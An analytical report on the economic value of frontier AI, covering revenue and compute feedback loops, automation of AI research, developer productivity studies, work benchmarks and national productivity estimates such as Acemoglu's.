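# The economic value of frontier AI, the automation of AI research, and what both imply for future capability

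## The argument and the measures it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI available at a given time, together with the companies that build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its models write software, answer questions, analyse documents and, working as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of about $105 billion a year in August 2026. The companies' researchers also use the models to help build the next ones.

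Do frontier AI's revenue and the work it does today justify expecting its capability to grow rapidly? "Rapidly" could mean that capability keeps rising at about its recent pace, which is already fast, or that the pace itself increases, which is a much stronger claim. Both versions of the argument depend on two feedback loops, one in markets and one inside the AI companies.

### The investment loop

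A better model does more useful work, which customers pay for. Their payments, and the prospect of more, attract investment, which buys the computing power to train a still better model. You and Bye call this the compute feedback loop. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published in January 2026 by OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the company's version as a flywheel. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. The two grew at similar rates, but this doesn't show which drove the other, because a company that bought capacity to keep up with demand would produce the same pattern.

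Every arrow in the loop is a claim about the world, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

Models can improve at well-defined tasks with checkable answers without becoming more useful for the messy work customers want done. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. One worry there was that a model may need large volumes of "last-mile" data, the records specific to a particular job, before it can do that job well.

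Usefulness also doesn't have to produce revenue, because competition can pass the gains to customers. The link currently looks strong. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, Azhar (2026) found that more than 80% of the company's current revenue came from models six months old or less. That figure probably overstates the effect of new capability, since customers who move from an old model to a new one bring their existing spending with them.

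Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies' budgets come largely from outside investors, who provide money based on their expectations of the future, and much less from current revenue. Investment can therefore far exceed revenue, and it can also dry up while revenue is still growing.

The money can buy more computing power only if chips and electricity are available. Capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here goes mainly to chips, data centres and power supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole because others held so much of the world's supply. Once the two companies use most of that supply, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production does.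 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

So far, capability has risen steadily with training computing power, but the gains have been expensive. Epoch AI measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that ten times the training computing power adds about 15 points, so each further 15 points would take another tenfold increase. Without better algorithms or cheaper chips, spending has to keep multiplying to maintain the pace.

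### The research loop

At the AI companies, models write and debug the code for experiments, filter training data and build practice environments for future models. One company employee at the 2025 workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made alone. If this kind of work yields better algorithms, data or training methods, the next model gets more capability from the same computing power, an improvement called software progress. The new model can then take on a larger share of the research, and the cycle can repeat. The limit of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work. Some people apply that phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, but this report uses the narrow meaning.

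A company that already has the chips could speed up its research loop with little new outside revenue. Outsiders might not notice, since researchers often use new models before the public can, and Toner and colleagues consider a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret. Cunningham and colleagues model a related case, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms but not much better at the broader work people pay for. Revenue alone, whether flat or booming, therefore cannot show whether the research loop is fast.

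Either half of this loop could fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model that is better at general tasks may not help with the particular activity that holds research back, and that more research may not yield better systems. Some improvements are also limited. If software already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum efficiency, neither humans nor AI can more than double its efficiency.

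Experiments also use computing power, so the research loop depends on the investment loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that limited computing power for experiments and limited training data could slow software progress even as the automated workforce grows. How much these limits matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as computing power for experiments. If it is low, even a very large number of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

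Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of such a loop by giving each arrow an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one percent, and multiplying the elasticities around the loop. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that each 1% gain in capability raises the flow of new improvements by 0.4%. The strength of the loop is then 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. Halving either elasticity would halve the strength, and if either were zero there would be no loop, however strong the other arrow. In their basic model of AI research, progress accelerates without growth in human researchers or computing power only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the automated researchers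 improve.

The two loops already meet inside single companies. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which measures effort and not progress. The same text credits an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with helping to cut the cost of serving customers by 20%, so AI-assisted engineering directly benefited the company's finances.

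### Four meanings of "value"

People who disagree about the value of AI are sometimes talking about different quantities. An invented coding assistant can keep them apart.

A freelance programmer would pay up to $1,000 a month for the assistant, but the subscription costs $200. Each month the seller spends $120 on computing power for this programmer's requests and another $100 per subscriber on research, training and overheads. The seller has a million subscribers.

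The user gains $1,000 of value, or $800 after paying. Economists call the $800 consumer surplus, which is what users would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay. Only the $200 the user pays shows up as revenue. After the direct cost of serving the customer, the seller has $80 left, a gross margin of 40%. After research, training and overheads as well, it has lost $20. Investors may still value the company at $48 billion, or 20 times its yearly revenue of $2.4 billion, because they are buying a share of profits in later years, when they expect the cost of research to be spread across many more subscribers.

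Now a rival appears and the seller halves its price.

| Per subscriber, per month | At $200 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most the user would pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Consumer surplus | $800 | $900 |
| Revenue | $200 | $100 |
| Direct cost of serving | $120 | $120 |
| Gross profit | $80 | −$20 |
| Research, training and overheads | $100 | $100 |
| Operating result | −$20 | −$120 |

The assistant is exactly as capable as before and the programmer is better off, but revenue per subscriber has halved and the gross margin has turned negative, so each new subscriber at this price adds to the loss. Real prices do fall this much. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) announced an 80% cut to the price of the GPT-5.6 Luna model. Costs can also change without users seeing any difference. If the seller kept its old price and achieved the 20% saving that Friar describes, the cost would fall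 from $120 to $96, turning a $20 loss into a $4 profit.

The gap between profit and valuation is just as wide in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported a valuation of $965 billion, about 22 times annualised revenue, while the company projected a quarterly operating margin of roughly 5%. Such a valuation is a forecast that investors have backed with money, so citing it as evidence that AI will keep growing is partly citing their belief that it will.

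### The other measures

AI companies mostly publicise their run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, extrapolated to a full year. A growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year. If the coding assistant's subscribers, each paying $200 a month, had climbed steadily from half a million in January to a million in December, the December run rate would be $2.4 billion and the year's revenue about $1.8 billion.

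Revenue can also rise with no change in capability, through diffusion, as existing capabilities spread to more users and uses. If model progress stopped tomorrow, You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while. For whole economies, the usual measure is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when a country produces more with the same workers and equipment.

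Effective compute is training computing power multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress. Training computing power grows fivefold a year, and by one common estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues adopt, algorithms need only a third as much computing power each year as the year before to reach the same result. Effective compute therefore grows fifteenfold a year. This calculation assumes that an efficiency gain is equally large at every scale, but Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found faster algorithmic progress at frontier scale than in small training runs. Some of the software gain may therefore exist only because computing power grew alongside it.

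Research uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers. The speedup on a single task can overstate it. If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of a week, and the uplift is about 1.8. The effect on progress may be even smaller, since researchers are only one input.

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that would take an expert eight hours, however long the agent itself runs. The tasks come from software work, so this does not mean that the agent could do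 half of an ordinary office day's work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that still tested the newest models.

### The two cases

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups, one expecting fast progress to very advanced AI and the other an earlier plateau. Each group could reconcile its view with evidence that seemed to contradict it. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau could see a basic limit of intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could see a shortage of good software tools.

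People who expect rapid growth point out that both loops are already operating. AI companies' revenue has kept multiplying at a size where other technology companies slowed down, investors have responded, and capability has risen along with computing power. Each generation of models also takes over research tasks that the last one could not do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus as making the closing of the research loop its core business plan. Those who expect rapid growth consider the bottlenecks real but temporary, because faster research also removes them faster. Their case does not depend on a sudden leap. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines current growth in computing power and algorithms with deliberately conservative assumptions, and its median estimate for automating more than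 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

Sceptics need to refute only one step of the argument, and they dispute different ones. Some doubt the present value because they suspect that the gains users report are larger than the resulting gains in a firm's output. Others accept the value but doubt the finances. Azhar thinks Anthropic's prospectus leaves open whether the company can grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Still others would accept that profits are healthy but infer little from them about the future, because customers pay for what models can already do. You and Bye raise the possibility that the revenue surge of 2026 came from coding agents crossing a single threshold, and that it will flatten as that market fills. A similar doubt applies to the research loop. AI may have taken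 over the parts of research that are easiest to specify and check, in which case quick progress on them only brings researchers to the harder parts sooner.

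## What AI adds to the output of workers and firms

Software is the best place to test whether users report larger gains than their employers see. Programmers adopted AI early, and their work leaves dated records of each change, review and published version. Software is also the field where generative AI has advanced furthest, so gains there may overstate the gains in other kinds of work.

### Timing single tasks

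In the best-known experiment, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), covers 16 developers and 246 tasks in mature projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

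This result is no longer a good measure of what AI can do. The models are long out of date, the confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%, and experts working on code they already know well have less to gain from AI than most people. The gap between perceived and actual time matters more today. Someone who thought AI had cut a 100-minute task to 80 minutes typically spent 119 minutes on it.

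METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers' tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) still thinks developers were probably getting a bigger speedup from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it doesn't trust its own estimate of the speedup's size.

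Participants in METR's study had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers were unwilling to do so. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

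A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. A hypothetical developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to about two hours. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer withholds the twenty-hour task, the trial records a saving of only 5%.

Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken, and some chose different tasks, or wrote more documentation and tests, when they had AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimated the hidden speedup using assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects. It arrived at 20%, compared with about 6% in the raw data. This estimate gives some idea of the scale of the problem, but it can't replace timings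 for the tasks that developers never submitted.

People who turn down $50 an hour because they would have to work without AI evidently value it. They may value it because it makes them faster or because it makes the work less tedious, but only the added speed gives their employer more output.

### One company's doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, and merging it adds them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a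 2.09-fold increase.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same months to remove company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, whether or not they used the AI tools that the researchers could track. Better models, AI review bots and unrelated changes could all have contributed, so the researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

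Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Those methods probably understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while the lightest gained nothing, though this may be because more productive people use AI more.

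People don't seem to have gamed this target, such as by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was much larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero). That fits the slowdown Becker and colleagues found in mature projects.

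The extra output looks cheap. Spending on Claude Code, which had become the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI accounts for 14 to 23 of each developer's monthly pull requests, as the range implies, each extra one cost roughly $37 to $61 in Claude Code fees, excluding other AI tools and staff time. The study did not measure what the added code was worth, so it cannot show whether the spending was worthwhile.

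Human review fell behind. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would mostly miss faults that take a year to surface and any decline in how well the staff understand their own product.

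*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend elsewhere, in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Another human formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this rate held steady throughout. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Ordinary AI-assisted pull requests differed little from the rest, and the difference vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may explain it.

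*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of high volume, although AI reviewers could in principle absorb the extra load. In the survey, 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments are valid, which is a new kind of reviewing. Interviews suggested that rising volume pushes teams to adopt AI review.

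### Why a fivefold speedup becomes 47%

Suppose writing code is 40% of a developer's job and AI makes it five times faster. Work that used to fill a week now takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of a week, so the developer can produce 1/0.68, or 1.47, times as much. The rest of the job, which includes working out what to build and getting it approved, takes as long as before and now accounts for 88% of the developer's time.

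| What changes | Time needed for a week's former output | Output per week |
|---|---|---|
| Coding becomes five times faster | 0.68 weeks | 1.47 times |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0.60 weeks | 1.67 times |
| Coding becomes five times faster, but checking it adds 0.1 weeks | 0.78 weeks | 1.28 times |

The employer may gain even less. If developers do a fifth of the firm's work and everyone else works as before, the firm can produce 1/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.68), or about 1.07 times as much. This also assumes customers want 7% more of what it sells. If they don't, the firm can cut hours or lower its prices.

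In practice, people change the mix of tasks in their jobs, which this arithmetic treats as fixed. When code takes less time to write, a team can build five prototypes and spend less time arguing about which one to build. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers' pull requests rose 86%, the largest proportional gain of any group, probably because AI let people who had shipped little code start contributing again. The best attempt to measure how far such switching can go uses data from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

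Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers there from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were already using AI undetected. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by about 40%. The cumulative gain rose to 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and to 180% with agents that work on their own. The effect was smaller for work further removed from typing code.

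| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version for people to use, so it comes closest to a finished product. But 30% more releases, each with more in it, could amount to much more than 30% more software, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. The 17-fold rise in lines of code, at the other end of the table, mostly shows that lines of code are a poor measure of output.

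They use this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, and human effort is held fixed, output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is the code, H is the human effort, both start at 1, and the exponents follow from the 0.25. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code raises it by barely more than that.

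An elasticity measured on the tools of 2022 to 2026 reflects how people worked with those tools, though, and it may change. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and the full set of tools raised them by 30%, so the final stage has also improved with each generation. An agent that could be trusted to test and approve its own changes would reduce the bottleneck directly. The company with the doubling mandate had already taken a step in that direction by letting AI approve some of its changes.

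More software adds value only if somebody wants it. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and found a broad increase since mid-2025, with sharp rises on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share never gained even a modest audience. The extra applications may be bad, or people may be slow to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Total use is also a severe test of demand, because people have limited time for apps, and the data exclude software that firms write for themselves or sell to other firms.

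### Handing over a whole project

In all of these studies a person could do what the AI couldn't, whereas the Remote Labor Index tests AI without that help. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real freelance commissions, such as redesigning an engagement ring around a different stone or animating an advertisement for a tree surgeon. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours and $140,000 of professional work, or an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where they rate the AI's work at least as good.

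On one benchmark of practical work, the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Few such benchmarks have risen this much in thirteen months. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the setup. For the July results, they gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. A paying customer could use the same setup, so that part of the gain is real too.

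The jump also matters commercially. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had cost that much, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate, more than the average professional charged, and about $360 at 41.3%. The client would still have to tell the good results from the bad, which can be hard. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model supposedly behind the picture was crude and misshapen. An AI judge that the Center built as a substitute for human graders overestimated the newest models' success by a factor of two to three.

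Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. This limits how far METR's time horizon, which is based on software tasks, applies to other work. Current models can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, even though they finish some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

AI looks far more capable on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,320 tasks drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, across 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Most of the tasks produce documents, spreadsheets or presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks unlabeled versions by the AI and a human professional. CoinGeek reported that when the benchmark came out in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of the time and GPT-5 38.8%. By December GPT-5.2 had reached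 70.9%, the figure that Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*, and the top score later rose to roughly 74%.

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test on the newest models and rates them against one another on a scale like the one used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the next two models have 1857 and 1856. Under the usual chess formula, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the top three are nearly tied. The ratings don't measure how often any of these models would beat a human professional.

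GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks but on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. Writing a good report from supplied files is evidently much easier for AI than producing a 3D model, a video or a floor plan that a client would accept. Estimates of the share of professional work AI can do therefore depend heavily on how the tasks were chosen.

Neither test covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas a good part of the work in most jobs is working out what needs to be done.

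Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, giving them 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This doesn't mean they would save 65% of an employee's time, since fixing a flawed chart can take longer than drawing it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two newer models, tested in November, also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

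### What firms say they have gained

The most quoted figure on firms' returns from generative AI is also one of the weakest. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the NANDA project at MIT, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return. The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from people at industry conferences, and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95% figure covers only tools built for a specific business task and excludes general chatbots, which far more organisations had deployed. About 60% of organisations had looked into a task-specific tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% reported having one in use with a marked effect. By the report's numbers, then, one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one.

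A much better survey, *Firm Data on AI*, is also fairly discouraging. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They recruited most of the executives through central banks, which check who is answering. About 69% of the firms used AI, most commonly to generate text, but 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years.

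That doesn't necessarily mean 89% of firms gained nothing. An executive would hardly notice a gain of half a percent among everything else that affects sales. If competitors adopt the same tools and prices fall, sales per employee can stay flat while customers benefit. Most of the three-year window was also before capable agents existed, and the company-wide surge that He and colleagues observed came just after the survey closed.

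Light use is probably a bigger reason. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If they got three hours' work done in that time, they gained 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, or about 4%. The definition of "uses AI" also varies. The US Census Bureau's survey put adoption at 18% of businesses in December 2025, and published estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

All these surveys ask people to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which nobody observes. Becker and colleagues showed that skilled people can get even the direction of AI's effect wrong for tasks they have just finished. METR's May 2026 survey of AI users asks about speed and value separately, which helps because the two are often confused. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten is ten times faster, but may have gained very little if the dashboard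 wasn't worth ten hours, or even two. METR still calls surveys a flawed complement to other evidence, mainly because people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Surveys are more reliable on what respondents know directly, such as whether they use AI, what they pay for it and what they plan to do next.

The executives are more hopeful about AI than their experience so far would suggest. Over the next three years, they expect it to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average, and the American executives expect 2.25%. Both figures are small compared with the gain at a software company whose developers produce 50% more code. They are closer to the 7% in the worked example, which required a fifth of the firm's work to speed up by 47%. Few of the surveyed firms are close to that yet.

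## What shows in national productivity, jobs and welfare

Suppose contract review accounts for 2% of all spending in an economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce about 0.2% more (10% of 2%) with the same labour and capital. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem, and it holds well for small changes. It lets them estimate a national gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks.

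### Acemoglu's estimate, then and now

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He took four inputs from other work:

- AI could do or assist with 20% of US work, weighted by wages. This came from a study in which GPT-4 rated more than 19,000 job tasks.
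- Using AI would be profitable for 23% of that work. The figure came from a study of computer vision, and Acemoglu extended it to everything else.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost, the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment and 14% at a customer-service company.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the work in question, so a 27% saving on labour is a 14.4% saving overall.

The product of 0.20, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.535 is 0.0066, or 0.66%. Acemoglu suspected that even this was too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowered the estimate to 0.53%.

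These inputs date from before capable agents, and three of them now look low. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI multiplied output per developer by about 1.5 to 2.1, cutting the labour in each pull request by roughly a third to a half. Software is a favourable case, so 40% is a fairly generous figure for the average task. The 23% is the least reliable input, because a factory that wants cameras to inspect its parts may need a purpose-built system, while an office worker can give a new kind of document to the chatbot the firm already pays for. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use 50% instead. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 30% as its middle assumption for the share of work exposed to AI.

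| Input | Acemoglu | Updated | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 30% | 1.0% |
| Exposed work where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Ten-year gain with all inputs in the column | 0.66% | 3.2% | |

The new total is nearly five times the old one. Most of the increase comes from the first two rows, which together raise the share of work AI affects from 4.6% to 15%. With Acemoglu's 4.6%, the gain could not exceed about 2.5% even if AI did all the affected work for free. Acemoglu himself wrote that only a larger share of affected tasks would change his answer much. The result therefore depends more on how many tasks firms give AI than on how good AI is at each one.

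Others have used similar formulas and arrived at very different numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares them. Aghion and Bunel get 6.8% over ten years, mainly because they assume that AI could affect 60% of work. Korinek and colleagues get 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% over six years, depending on the scenario.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, about 20% over ten years, but it isn't comparable with Acemoglu's. The paper multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a 175% productivity gain and a 57% labour share, and leaves out the profitability step. It also uses the gain in output per hour where Acemoglu uses the share of cost saved. A 175% gain means producing 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%. Using 64% lowers the estimate to about 7%, and also applying Acemoglu's 23% for profitability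 lowers it to 1.7%.

### New tasks, wider automation and faster science

Acemoglu's headline estimate covers only work that people already do. He agrees that new tasks could raise productivity more than making existing tasks cheaper, but leaves them out. Some new tasks would also be harmful, such as producing deepfakes or defending against AI-assisted hacking. In one calculation, which he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while making people 0.72% worse off.

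The share of tasks that AI can do is also growing. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the economy is growing 15% a year. In their modest scenario, GDP is only 1.6% higher. The paper, which comes from Anthropic's research institute, assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The extreme scenario assumes that AI capability grows rapidly, so the paper isn't evidence that it will.

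Acemoglu left AI's effect on science out of his estimate because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called him a prisoner of his own assumptions, since an estimate that stops at year ten would mislead readers if many of the gains came in years ten to fifteen. The exclusion looks harder to defend now that *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research.

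Korinek and colleagues find that faster research would add well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical work still slows research and new ideas take years to accumulate. They say this is probably a lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

### The official figures

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau first estimated 3.6%. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, up from the 2.1% in the bureau's earlier *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 1.3 percentage point revision to the quarterly rate is about four times the yearly contribution from AI that the updated calculation implies.

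Longer periods are more informative. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

AI seems to explain only part of the recent rise in productivity growth. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts growth at about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022, a rise of 1.1 percentage points. An AI gain of 3.2% spread evenly over ten years would account for about 0.3 of those points, and even Aghion and Bunel's inputs would account for only about 0.7. The timing also makes a large AI effect less likely, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and few firms made serious use of AI for some time afterwards. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup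 mostly predates generative AI.

The economist Alex Imas reads the data more optimistically. He had argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains found in experiments were not yet reaching the national statistics, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to productivity. That revision is weak evidence about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged. AI would let firms produce the same output in fewer hours, but so would any other way of saving labour.

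*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares information, finance and professional services, which are more exposed to AI, with less exposed industries. Productivity seems to grow faster in the exposed group, but AI doesn't appear to be the cause, because the trends in all the groups have been fairly consistent over time.

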